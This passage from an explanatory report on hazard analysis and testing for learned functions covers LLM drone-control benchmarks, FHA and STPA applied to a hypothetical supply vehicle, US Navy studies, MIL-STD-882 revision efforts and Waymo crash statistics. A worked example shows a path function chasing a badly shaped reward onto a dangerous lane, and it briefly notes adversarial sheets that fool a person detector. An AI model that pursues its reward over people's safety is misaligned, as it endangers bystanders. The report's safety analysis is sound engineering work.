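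Two models with nearly the same success rate also had very different collision rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro collided with something in 4.3% of its steps, and the robotics version in 0.1%. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested the models without any training on aerial tasks, and they note earlier findings that such models handle aerial views worse than ground-level views. Distribution shift may therefore explain the scores, but so would weak spatial reasoning in general. Larger models tended to do better, so the success rates will probably rise.

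Models do much better when other software handles the flying. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) gave models commands such as taking off or flying to a coordinate, and left stabilisation and navigation to a conventional autopilot. They ran more than 1,000 simulated flights. Eight of the eleven models completed 90% to 100% of six flying missions. On real quadcopters, models from five providers flew a previously unseen mission, and all ten attempts succeeded.

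A conventional script completed a longer simulated mission of 37.8 minutes, but six of nine scored trials failed when language models supervised the same mission. Ramos Silva and Burke traced the difficulty to how the system kept its record of the mission. The mission's starting point, legs and completion condition existed only in the model's context window, which is the text that the model can use at one time. The drone software had information only about the current leg, but its messages seemed to describe the whole mission, and the models acted on them. The interface was therefore partly at fault, and Ramos Silva and Burke count such failures separately from the models' own. In the supply vehicle, by contrast, the current mode is a stored value that an engineer can read and the software cannot recall incorrectly.

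Models can also fail to recognise that they have finished. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) covers 160 single-drone runs with each model and sorts the failures into six types. In one type, the drone reaches the target area but the model never declares arrival. In one episode, where the instruction was to fly to a cyclist, Gemini 3.7 Flash entered the target area at step 7 and declared arrival at once. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, entered at step 28 and came within 1.7 metres of the cyclist, but it never declared arrival. It drifted out again and was 11 metres away when time ran out. A programmer who wrote this task as a state machine would have had to include an event for reaching the target and decide what follows it.

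Results also vary between runs of the same task. The clearest figures come from *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit rather than an unmanned aircraft. Each model attempted 73 emergency tasks three times. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash had almost the same average success rate (58.9% and 59.4%), but qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks, compared with only 42.5% for gemini-3.5-flash.

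These figures also show that gemini-3.5-flash is dependable on some tasks and much less so on others. If it had a 59.4% chance of success on every run of every task, it would succeed three times in a row on about 21% of tasks, since 0.594³ ≈ 0.21. The actual figure is twice that. An average success rate does not reveal which tasks are the dependable ones. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps omitted in failed runs appeared in another run of the same task by the same model, so the omissions were often lapses in carrying out a procedure that the model could produce on another occasion.

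Smaller robot experiments also found variation between repeated runs. *RAIDER* (2025) tested a robot agent that detects and recovers from problems during a task, running ten test cases ten times each at a temperature of zero. Most cases succeeded consistently, but two had lower success rates. *RoboWits* (2026) evaluated robot planners three times with different random seeds. It treats their scores on individual tasks as indicative only, because the uncertainty on some tasks was so large.

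A user study for *SHRIMP* (2026), a system that turns typed instructions into plans for a robot arm, shows one way a change in a language model's output can make the arm fail. One participant succeeded in the first trial and failed in the next two "despite giving the same prompts". In some such failures, the model had put the arm's basic movements in a different order, which left the joints in an awkward position from which the arm could not reach its target. Participants could see the plan and often adjusted their instructions to compensate, and 22 of them felt more proficient as the trials went on.

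## What can hazard analysis establish about learned behaviour?

Nobody can list in advance everything a learned decision function will do, but an analyst can still work out what would happen if it did the wrong thing. For the supply vehicle, the consequences depend on its weight and speed, who is nearby, and whether anything else can stop it in time. These facts all lie outside the function, so the analyst can establish them without understanding the network.

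### The consequences of a bad output

In a functional hazard analysis (FHA), the analyst considers what happens if the output of each system function is wrong, missing, late, early or held too long. The Department of Defense added FHA to MIL-STD-882 as a task in the 2012 edition. The analyst traces each fault to the worst mishap it could credibly cause, assigns a severity and a software control category, and uses them to look up the software criticality index in the standard's matrix.

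Suppose the developers give the supply vehicle a learned path function and train it with the reward from the earlier example, 10 points for a delivery minus 1 for each second in yield. Once a second, the function sends a path and a speed to the motor controller, a small pre-programmed unit that follows the latest path and brakes if none arrives for two seconds. The transition table and the learned person detector stay in place.

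| Path output | What the vehicle does | Worst credible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | drives at full speed along a lane where people step out 2 metres ahead | hits a person | catastrophic |
| Missing | brakes and waits for the operator | delays a delivery | negligible |
| One second late | goes 2 metres too far before it turns, and runs onto a footpath | hits a person | catastrophic |
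| One second early | turns 2 metres too soon and scrapes a wall | a few thousand dollars of damage | negligible |
| Held too long | keeps driving straight ahead through the workshop door, because the path computer has frozen and repeats its last message | hits a person | catastrophic |

The person detector affects only the control category, not the severity column. On the footpath, the detector might stop the vehicle in time, but it uses the same camera as the path function, so a dirty lens could disable both. In the lane where people step out 2 metres ahead, even a perfect detector would be too late, because the vehicle needs 3 metres to stop from full speed. The path function therefore belongs in category 1, and its index is 1.

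The table also leads to some remedies. The designers can number the messages and make the motor controller brake when the number stops rising, so that a frozen path has the same effect as a missing one. They can verify this change with a written specification and ordinary tests. The "missing" row then needs review, because a vehicle that stops in front of an emergency exit may cause more harm than a late delivery.

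Every entry would be the same if a programmer had written the path function as rules. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a study for the US Navy, also found no gap in FHA as a way to identify safety-significant functions, because severity, control category and index do not depend on whether a function is learned.

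FHA also avoids the problem of countless inputs, because a path can hurt somebody in only a few ways. It can lead into a person, past a spot where a person may appear too late for the vehicle to avoid them, off the edge of a loading ramp, or into another vehicle. The analyst has to divide a network's "wrong" row by effect, whereas with written rules the analyst could also divide it by cause, one branch of the code at a time.

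### Unsafe control when nothing has failed

FHA treats a bad output as a fault in the function. But when the path function sends the vehicle behind the parked lorries, it is doing what its training rewarded, and every component works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover such cases as well as failures. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a talk at a US defence industry conference, reproduces a table by Roel Dobbe that applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Two of those lessons are that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe and that reliable software is not necessarily safe.

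STPA begins with the losses the system must avoid, which for the supply vehicle are injury to people and damage to property. The analysts then name the hazards, such as the vehicle driving itself when it is too close to a person to stop.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the yard, the operator starts and overrides the vehicle, the transition logic decides whether it may drive, the path function sets its course and speed, and the motor controller carries these out. Camera pictures, wheel speeds and a status display provide the feedback. The diagram also includes the developers, who control the path function through its training data and reward, and the yard manager, who decides where lorries park. With both in the diagram, the analysts can see that nobody tells the developers when the parking arrangements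 change.

The analysts then take each instruction in the diagram and ask in which circumstances it would be unsafe. STPA calls the results unsafe control actions. For the instruction to slow down, the usual questions give these:

- Not given: the path function keeps the speed at 2 metres per second past a row of parked lorries.
- Given where it creates a hazard: the vehicle slows to a crawl in the middle of a forklift crossing.
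- Given too early, too late or in the wrong order: the vehicle slows only when it is already beside the first lorry.
- Ended too soon or continued too long: the vehicle speeds up before it has passed the last lorry.

The question about ending too soon also fits the Tempe crash. Uber's classifier kept dropping the class it had just given the woman, and the fixed rules then discarded her earlier positions. An analyst can ask what the rules do when a classification ends after half a second, even without knowing why a network would end it. That question is easy to choose after the crash, though, and STPA does not guarantee that a team would have asked it about this signal beforehand.

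### From an unsafe action to a requirement

For the vehicle that passes the lorries without slowing down, the designers can calculate what they have to require. Let v be its speed in metres per second and d the distance in metres at which a person may first come into view. The vehicle covers 0.5v + v²/2 metres before it stops, which takes 0.5 + v seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 × (0.5 + v) metres. The two distances together must not exceed d, and solving for v gives:

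v ≤ √(2d + 2.5) − 2

With a view of 7 metres, the vehicle may travel at its top speed of 2 metres per second. With a view of 4 metres, the limit is about 1.2 metres per second, and behind the lorries, where the view is 2 metres, it is about 0.55 metres per second.

The designers can place this requirement in the design, in the operation of the yard or in the training. Under the standard's order of remedies, they should first try to eliminate the hazard by removing the lane from the paths that the function can select. If the workshop has no other access, they can program the motor controller to limit speed in that lane to 0.5 metres per second, whatever speed the path function sends. They could also ask the yard manager to keep lorries away from the lane, but a driver who has not heard of the rule could still bring one there.

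With only a speed limit added, the vehicle would still take the lane. Driving its 20 metres would take 40 seconds instead of 10, but the reward deducts points only for time in yield, so the lane would still score about 9 points and the open side of the yard 4. If the developers also deduct a point for every second of delay, including delay from slow driving, the lane scores 10 − 1 − 30 = −21, and training will favour the open side.

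With the new reward, the function will probably choose the open side, but nobody can check every situation in which it might still choose the lane. The speed limit, by contrast, holds in all of those situations. Analysts therefore get the firmest result from a requirement that designers can implement outside the learned function.

### Training data, labels and rewards as causes

In the last step of STPA, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. With pre-programmed logic, they examine the information the software stores and the rules that use it. If a programmer had written a variable called "view blocked", for example, the analysts could ask when its value would be out of date. A network has no such identifiable variable, so the analysts have to trace the scenario back to how the developers trained the network.

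In one scenario, the developers recorded all their training journeys in a month when the lorries were parked elsewhere, so the function had no chance to learn that people step out from behind them. In another, the reward favours the lane.

Labels can cause harm even when the training pictures are good. Suppose 200 of the person detector's training pictures show somebody within 8 metres who is almost completely hidden by a lorry, with only a foot or an elbow visible. The labellers overlooked the person in 120 of them and entered 0 instead of 1. If the network finds nothing that distinguishes the other 80 pictures, it will give all 200 the same score s. With squared error, a common measure of how far the scores are from the labels, the average error is

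0.4 × (1 − s)² + 0.6 × s²

This is smallest at s = 0.4, the share of pictures labelled 1. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the vehicle drives on. The network has reproduced its labels as well as it can. If the developers test it on similar pictures labelled by the same people, they will count 60% of the results as correct, although the network has missed a person in every picture.

This scenario leads to a requirement that two people label each picture separately, and that the picture receives a 1 if either of them sees somebody. If each overlooks 60% of the hidden people independently of the other, both overlook 36%, so the score rises to 0.64 and the vehicle stops. In practice their mistakes would not be fully independent, because a foot that one labeller misses is probably hard for the other to see too. The developers would have to measure how often the two disagree before relying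 on the 0.64 figure.

Green reproduces a longer list of causal factors, which Johnson compiled for AI in military decision aids. The factors before deployment include biased or incomplete data sets, missing rare cases, wrong labels and a cost function that rewards the wrong thing. Those after deployment include corrupted sensor data, operator error and situations too complex for the system. The list is a useful checklist, but not every item on it can cause an accident by itself. A wrong label can make the supply vehicle hit somebody, whereas a lack of explainability, which is also on the list, makes the wrong label harder to find.

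Safety engineers also disagree about deliberate attacks. Johnson's list includes them. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, does not consider them a system safety issue, but he wants developers to assess them because they affect confidence in a model. His position fits the standard's definition of a mishap as unintentional. But if an attacker hangs up a printed sheet that lowers the person score, the hazard in the yard is the same as with a bad label, and some of the remedies are the same too. If a separate security team deals with attacks, it and the safety team at least need to exchange findings.

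The same training data can contribute to opposite hazards. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) examined AI aids for air and missile defence. For a ship that defends itself, they drew two trees of failure modes concerning training data, one for an incoming hostile attack and one for an attack on non-hostiles. Developers who add examples to prevent one of these errors may make the other more likely, so analysts need to check a change in the data against both trees. In the supply yard, the corresponding pair is a collision with a person and a needless stop, which is usually harmless.

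Some US defence engineers want to apply hazard analysis to the data itself. Green mentions a data hazard assessment and a version of failure mode and effects analysis for data. Ordinarily, an engineer using that method takes each part of a machine, asks how it can fail and traces the effects on the whole machine. For data, a part might be the position record in each training journey, and its failures might be a missing value, a frozen one or one from the wrong vehicle. Green also expects safety engineers to be involved with a data set as early as the preliminary hazard analysis, when a programme can still collect different data.

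### The Navy's two delivery robots

Nagy, Sivapragasam and their colleague Loren Edwards made the most detailed attempt to carry out this work within MIL-STD-882E. They invented a system, which they called a sandbox, to trace its safety analysis from the mission down to the code. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the organisation behind Demmick's 2016 briefing, funded the study.

In the sandbox, two identical robots deliver hazardous and valuable packages to one person. A mission planner with several learned components selects the robots and routes. Pickup trucks carry the robots part of the way, and the robots walk the rest using satellite navigation. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function hands control to an image-recognition network, which identifies the recipient from the side and steers the robot towards them. Developers train this network mainly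 on synthetic pictures. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

The robots can cause this mishap even if both recognise the right person. The recipient leaves after the first package arrives, so if the second robot is late, it may hand its package to somebody else. A function trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the robots' speed and direction to keep them synchronised. An analyst can establish that a late output from this function is as serious an error as a wrong one without looking at the network.

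Nagy and Sivapragasam kept the existing FHA table and added three columns for which learned algorithm a function will use, why conventional code would not do, and why the function needs its degree of autonomy. For the next stage, subsystem hazard analysis, they wrote questions about the interfaces and the training data and added a column for each question's focus. One group of questions covers corrupted messages. For example, if the supply vehicle's position signal can freeze for two seconds, the developers would have to say whether the training data should include frozen positions, how many examples they need, and whether simulated examples resemble real ones.

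To decide which functions need this treatment, the study proposes defining an "AI Type" function as one that its developers built from data approximations or from samples of a larger population. This definition includes a good deal of ordinary software. The old scanner rule could qualify, because its 7-metre limit came from an assumed walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, which is an approximation. Including the rule may be reasonable, since the assumption about how people walk was its weakest part. But the definition identifies functions that depend on data without separating the readable ones from the unreadable ones.

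For the same reason, the study's worked example uses an easier case, the mission planner's naive Bayes classifier, which has 17 input attributes and five possible classes. Nagy and Sivapragasam chose it to keep the focus on the template. Such a classifier multiplies probabilities, each for one attribute and one class, so an engineer can read and question its constants individually. The example therefore gives little evidence about how well the template would work for the network that recognises the recipient. The system was also fictional and its implementation unfinished, so the study could not compare the analysis with any mishaps.

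### Reducing the function's control

The Navy study's central argument is about the level of rigor that a function's index requires. If a function could cause a catastrophic mishap and its control category is 1 or 2, its index is 1, and the programme must analyse the code, for example with MC/DC tests. Nagy and Sivapragasam think that probably nobody could complete all the index 1 tasks for a learned function, and they conclude that this leaves a considerable gap in software safety.

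The coverage tests are perhaps possible, but they would be almost worthless. The code of the supply vehicle's person detector contains hardly any decisions, so a handful of tests would achieve full MC/DC coverage without providing any information about the network's constants. This is arguably worse than being unable to do the tests, because a manager who wanted only to complete the required paperwork could do so.

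Until better analysis techniques exist, they propose reducing the safety significance of the learned function. In category 3, its index would be 2, which does not require code analysis. For each safety-significant learned function, they want developers to document whether a person or conventional hardware and software can check it. If neither can, the developers must describe the limits of the technique, the sources of the training data and whether an outside party will review them.

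For the supply vehicle, this means that the path function only proposes a path, which a separate controller has to approve, and that several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard. The speed limit in the lane would be one safeguard against hitting people who step out from behind lorries. It does not protect against a path that leads off a loading ramp, so the designers would need other safeguards there.

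The remedy has two weaknesses. The first, which Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge, is that the learned function is often the only part of the system that examines the data. In the sandbox, nothing else recognises the recipient, so a conventional program could check a robot's speed and position but not whether it has approached the right person. The second is that moving a function from index 1 to index 2 removes only the analysis of its code, and its architecture and design must still be analysed. The study lists as an open question what it means to analyse any of these when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

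The remedy is still a sensible use of the matrix. It requires the designers to build protection that works whatever the network does, following the same logic as placing the speed limit in the motor controller. However, changing the category on paper does not establish how much protection a simpler program or a human operator can provide.

### Fourteen tasks for learned functions

The Navy project then developed rigor tasks specifically for AI. Green describes fourteen, spread over five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and testing. The tasks a programme must carry out depend on how much confidence it needs in the function. In his slides for a 2022 symposium, Nagy listed 9, 4, 6, 6 and 7 tasks for the five stages. These add up to 32, so many tasks apply at more than one stage.

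On the requirements side, Nagy's accompanying paper proposes that a contractor deliver an AI development plan made up of five documents. One justifies the use of AI and its autonomy, and the others cover best practices, measurements, readiness for testing, and classes with missing or sparse data. Nagy calls confidence in the training data the "Achilles heel" for anyone who buys an AI-based system, because there was no official guidance on how much data is enough or how good it must be.

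His plan does not supply such a threshold either. The tasks consist largely of questions, such as where the training data come from, whether simulated data represent the real surroundings, and whether an independent party will check the success rate. In the index 1 tasks for conventional code, by contrast, a tester who applies MC/DC can say definitely whether the tests have met the criterion. Two reviewers who read the same answer to "is it enough?" may disagree, and the plan contains no criterion for deciding who is right. The questions are still worth asking, because a reviewer can object if a developer has to write down, for example, that every training journey took place in one month.

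### What remains unknown after the analysis

A team that had completed the FHA, the STPA and all fourteen tasks for the supply vehicle's path function would know which outputs are dangerous, how severe the results are and which safeguards apply to each. The analysis can show that a wrong path may kill somebody, but not whether the function chooses such a path once in a hundred journeys or once in a million. The team would have to estimate that probability from testing or some other evidence.

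The team also would not know whether it had found every causal factor. For the corrected transition table, the analyst could stop after 40 steps because there were no more. For a learned function, nothing shows that the list of causes is complete, so in practice the team stops when it runs out of ideas or time.

Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many causal factors both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 factors and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's factors, so it has probably found about half of all factors, which puts the total at 15 × 20 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This calculation assumes that whether one team finds a factor is independent of whether the other does. Engineers with similar training tend to think of the same causes and overlook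 the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

With a network, the team also cannot be sure that a cause it finds will lead to a failure. An analyst who finds a missing condition in written code can follow the branch and see what it does. But if the analyst finds that the training pictures contain no dark coats, the network may ignore people in dark coats or may still recognise them by their legs. The finding is a good reason to test with dark coats, and only the test can show whether the gap matters.

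### Are new methods necessary?

Engineers differ on whether existing hazard analysis is sufficient for learned functions. Dobbe recommends, in a table, that analysts include AI software and the organisations it depends on in an STPA. They can do this without first inventing a method for neural networks, which supports continuing to use existing methods. The finding that FHA works unchanged at the level of functions also supports this, as does the case of the supply vehicle, whose most serious problem appeared in a comparison of two distances.

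Nagy and Sivapragasam call current methodologies inadequate for the particular needs of learned functions, even though they found no gap in the first stage of FHA. Green expects AI's nondeterminism to introduce new causal factors, failure modes and hazards. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes a US Army aviation and missile safety office's initiatives on adapted risk management and on collecting data to certify AI-enabled systems.

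Green's prediction seems right about causal factors and less convincing about hazards. A mislabelled elbow is a new kind of cause, but a vehicle driving at a person is the same hazard whether the cause is a wrong label, a worn brake or a faulty table cell. Analysts can therefore keep their lists of losses and hazards, and most of the new work concerns the causes.

The disagreement depends largely on which component has to meet each requirement. Designers can assign the requirement to drive slowly past parked lorries to the motor controller and verify it with established methods. However, only the network can meet the requirement to recognise a person from an elbow. STPA will produce that requirement just as readily, but system-level analysis cannot show that the network meets it. Existing methods are therefore adequate for a learned function to the extent that designers can surround it with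 parts that are not learned. The Navy's sandbox is a hard case because the purpose of the last part of the journey is to recognise the recipient.

A direct comparison of the templates would be better evidence than these arguments. Researchers could give the same learned component to several teams, have some use the existing templates and others the new ones, and record which causal factors each group finds before testing reveals the actual faults. Neither the Navy study nor Green reports such a trial. Nagy and Sivapragasam do not say how many hazards their additional columns and questions revealed that the old tables would have missed, so the case for the new templates rests on their plausibility.

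### The unfinished revision of MIL-STD-882

In January 2021 the headquarters of US Air Force Materiel Command drafted a new edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882F, to address AI. Green quotes the draft's cover letter, which says that software hazard analysis had for years relied on the "premise of deterministic software", that this is no longer the case, and that the guidance in MIL-STD-882E on machine learning and AI is "woefully lacking".

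The complaint about missing guidance is fair, but the letter wrongly attributes the problem to nondeterminism, since a frozen network is normally deterministic. The problem is that hazard analysis assumes somebody wrote down the intended behaviour in enough detail for an analyst to compare the code with it, and that assumption no longer holds. If a standard defined AI by its nondeterminism, a contractor could argue that a frozen network is exempt from the AI tasks.

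According to Green, the draft brought AI into the software safety assurance process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. It also proposed an AI criticality matrix and index, both still under development. Their names suggest counterparts to the existing software matrix and index. The Navy study found that grades based on control and severity are the same for learned and conventional software, so a separate index would be of little use if it only graded functions that way again. It could be valuable if each grade required different work from that required for conventional software, such as checking labels and training data instead of analysing code.

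The Air Force's draft did not become the new standard. On 10 February 2021, the Defense Standardization Executive decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or adopt a civilian standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 possible civilian standards and drew up ten essential criteria. None of the criteria mentions AI. Only one standard, from the engineering society SAE International, seemed viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it gave insufficient guidance on analysing hardware, software and people.

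The group had more success with Change 1, the 2023 amendment on civilian harm. Hales lists only minor editorial updates beyond the text on that subject, and no guidance on AI. Green mentions more relevant ideas from August 2023 for later updates, including an enhanced FHA, rigor tasks for AI and a safety data management plan.

In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega still described MIL-STD-882F as conditional. If the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare the revision in increments, with MIL-STD-882G following MIL-STD-882F. Material on AI might therefore have to wait for MIL-STD-882G. On its web page *System Safety Engineering*, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), calls it imperative to develop the discipline further because of autonomous systems and AI, but the page still names MIL-STD-882E as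 the standard. GlobalSpec listed Change 1 as the most current version in June 2026, so the Air Force had apparently not issued MIL-STD-882F by then.

A programme that builds a system like the supply vehicle must therefore apply the 2012 matrix to its learned path function. The programme can reduce how much control the function has, agree on substitute tasks with the buyer, or record a high risk.

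## Can testing or formal proof supply the missing evidence?

Hazard analysis of the supply vehicle's path function could not establish how often the function chooses a dangerous path. The most direct way to find out is to run the vehicle and count the failures. At 50 journeys a day, testers will probably notice within a week if the function fails once in a hundred journeys, but if it fails once in a million, they will wait about 55 years on average for the first failure.

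### How long a vehicle must run without failing

Suppose the vehicle fails with probability p on each journey, whatever happened on earlier ones. It then completes n journeys without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p need a run so long that a vehicle with exactly that probability would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

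(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np must be at least 3, which gives

n ≈ 3/p

At 50 journeys a day, one supply vehicle would need the following times:

| Claim about failures per journey | Failure-free journeys | Time for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 164 years |

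The formula also works for hours. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of testing, or 342 years for one vehicle running nonstop. A hundred vehicles could do it in about three and a half years, provided none of them fails. If one failure occurs and the testers continue with the same software, the required total rises to about 4.7/p. With two failures, it rises to about 6.3/p.

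The bound follows from a model of software failure that two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied to flight control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take about 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

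In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence an observer can gain from failure-free testing. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one in two. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must have already expected roughly a million before the test, so the test contributed almost nothing.

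That prior belief might come from the developers' record, but even if a team's last five products all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one only a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, probability of doing the same. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic because no two projects are really alike. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

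### Conditions, repetition and repairs

The 3/p bound assumes that test journeys resemble real ones. Suppose the person detector misses one in every 100 people in dark coats. In a summer test, one journey in 1,000 meets such a person, so the vehicle fails on one journey in 100,000. In winter, one journey in 20 does, so the same software fails on one journey in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is for a program.

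The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers replay 100 recorded journeys 30 times each, they have 3,000 results, but a frozen, deterministic network gives the same answer every time it is shown the same journey, so the results support a limit no lower than 3 in 100. Similarly, successive pictures of one person walking past, taken at ten a second, amount to little more than one trial.

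Finally, the software has to stay the same throughout the test. Developers who find a fault want to repair it and count the test hours from before the repair together with those after it. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad repair can make a program worse without limit, and that only a long run after the repair can show that it did not. Repairing a neural network usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour across all inputs.

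Fixing faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose programmers removed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

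### Staged scenarios and searches

Most of those 3 million journeys would cross an empty yard. Testers can save time by staging the dangerous situation. If somebody steps out from behind a lorry on one journey in 1,000, and the vehicle fails to cope with one step-out in 1,000, it hits a person on one journey in a million. The testers then need only 3,000 failure-free step-outs. With a padded dummy on a rail and 100 trials a day, this takes a month instead of 164 years.

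This saving depends on knowing how often people step out, and that number could change overnight if a delivery driver starts taking a short cut between the lorries. The dummy must also look and move like the people in the yard. The result covers only this hazard, so the vehicle could pass every trial and still drive off the loading ramp.

Testers can choose scenarios systematically by listing the conditions that matter and combining them. Four conditions (light, weather, clothing and posture) with three values each make 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, such as fog with a dark coat. But they cover only a third of the triples, so they could easily miss a failure that requires dusk, rain and a dark coat together. As with MC/DC, full coverage does not reveal a condition missing from the list.

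A targeted search uses each result to choose the next test. A program varies the walker's speed and when the walker steps out, measures how close the vehicle came, and then tries values closer to those that gave the smallest gap. This can find failures that random testing would almost never find, such as the pattern of tiny pixel changes that reversed the person score in the earlier example.

A failure that a search finds in the real vehicle is conclusive evidence of a fault. But because the search deliberately targets bad cases, the number it finds can't be used to estimate how often they occur in the yard, and a search that finds none may have tested the wrong cases.

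### Simulated journeys

Simulation makes all of this cheaper and avoids damaging the dummy. Developers can also use it to estimate a failure rate if they correct for how often they chose each scenario. For example, if a person steps out on one in 1,000 real journeys but on every second simulated journey, they can count each resulting failure as 1/500. Five such failures in 10,000 simulated journeys then correspond to 5/500 = 0.01 failures per 10,000 real journeys, or one in a million.

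This figure describes the simulated yard. If dark coats stand out more there than in the real yard, the simulated detector will find people whom the real one would miss. Developers can check the simulator by staging the same step-outs in both yards, but 300 real trials without a failure only show that the real failure probability is below 1%. Confirming a simulated rate of one in a million would require the real tests that the simulation was meant to replace.

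A crash rate estimated in simulation may not match the rate on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates a whole traffic environment instead of a fixed set of scenarios. Its developers used about 6,000 runs to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, and estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. This is more than 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. They believe the result validates the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but they would have to compare it with Autoware's crashes on real roads to establish that.

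The simulator also gave the planner the true state of the traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the estimate does not account for perception errors. The same set-up for the supply vehicle would test the path function but not the person detector.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide the strongest evidence that operation itself can show whether a system is safe. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports a reduction of 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

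The human baseline comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method has passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million miles.

The 3/p bound helps to read these figures. In three cities Waymo had no crash with serious injuries, and its page gives the reduction in each as 100%. Dividing 3 by the miles driven gives the highest rate that is still compatible with that record at 95% confidence:

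| City | Million miles | Highest compatible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's driving record in Los Angeles is enough to show that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. Its record in Austin is barely enough to show this. In Atlanta, its cars have had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but that is too few miles to rule out a crash rate higher than that of human drivers.

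Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made an independent comparison. They read operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Collision Repair Mag lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than the human one in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it rests on only 555,000 miles, in which people would have had about two crashes at the average human rate.

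Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The comparison with the newest cars answers the objection that Waymo's modern cars were being compared with older ones.

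Other criticisms reduce the advantage without removing it. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because people never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also concedes that it cannot adjust for the time of day, that its cities have hardly any snow, and that its baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers.

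Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, which also skews injury comparisons. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but 87 of the driverless vehicles had no passengers. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, the injury rate was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. This does not affect comparisons of pedestrian injuries, for which Waymo reports 7 crashes against an expected 93.

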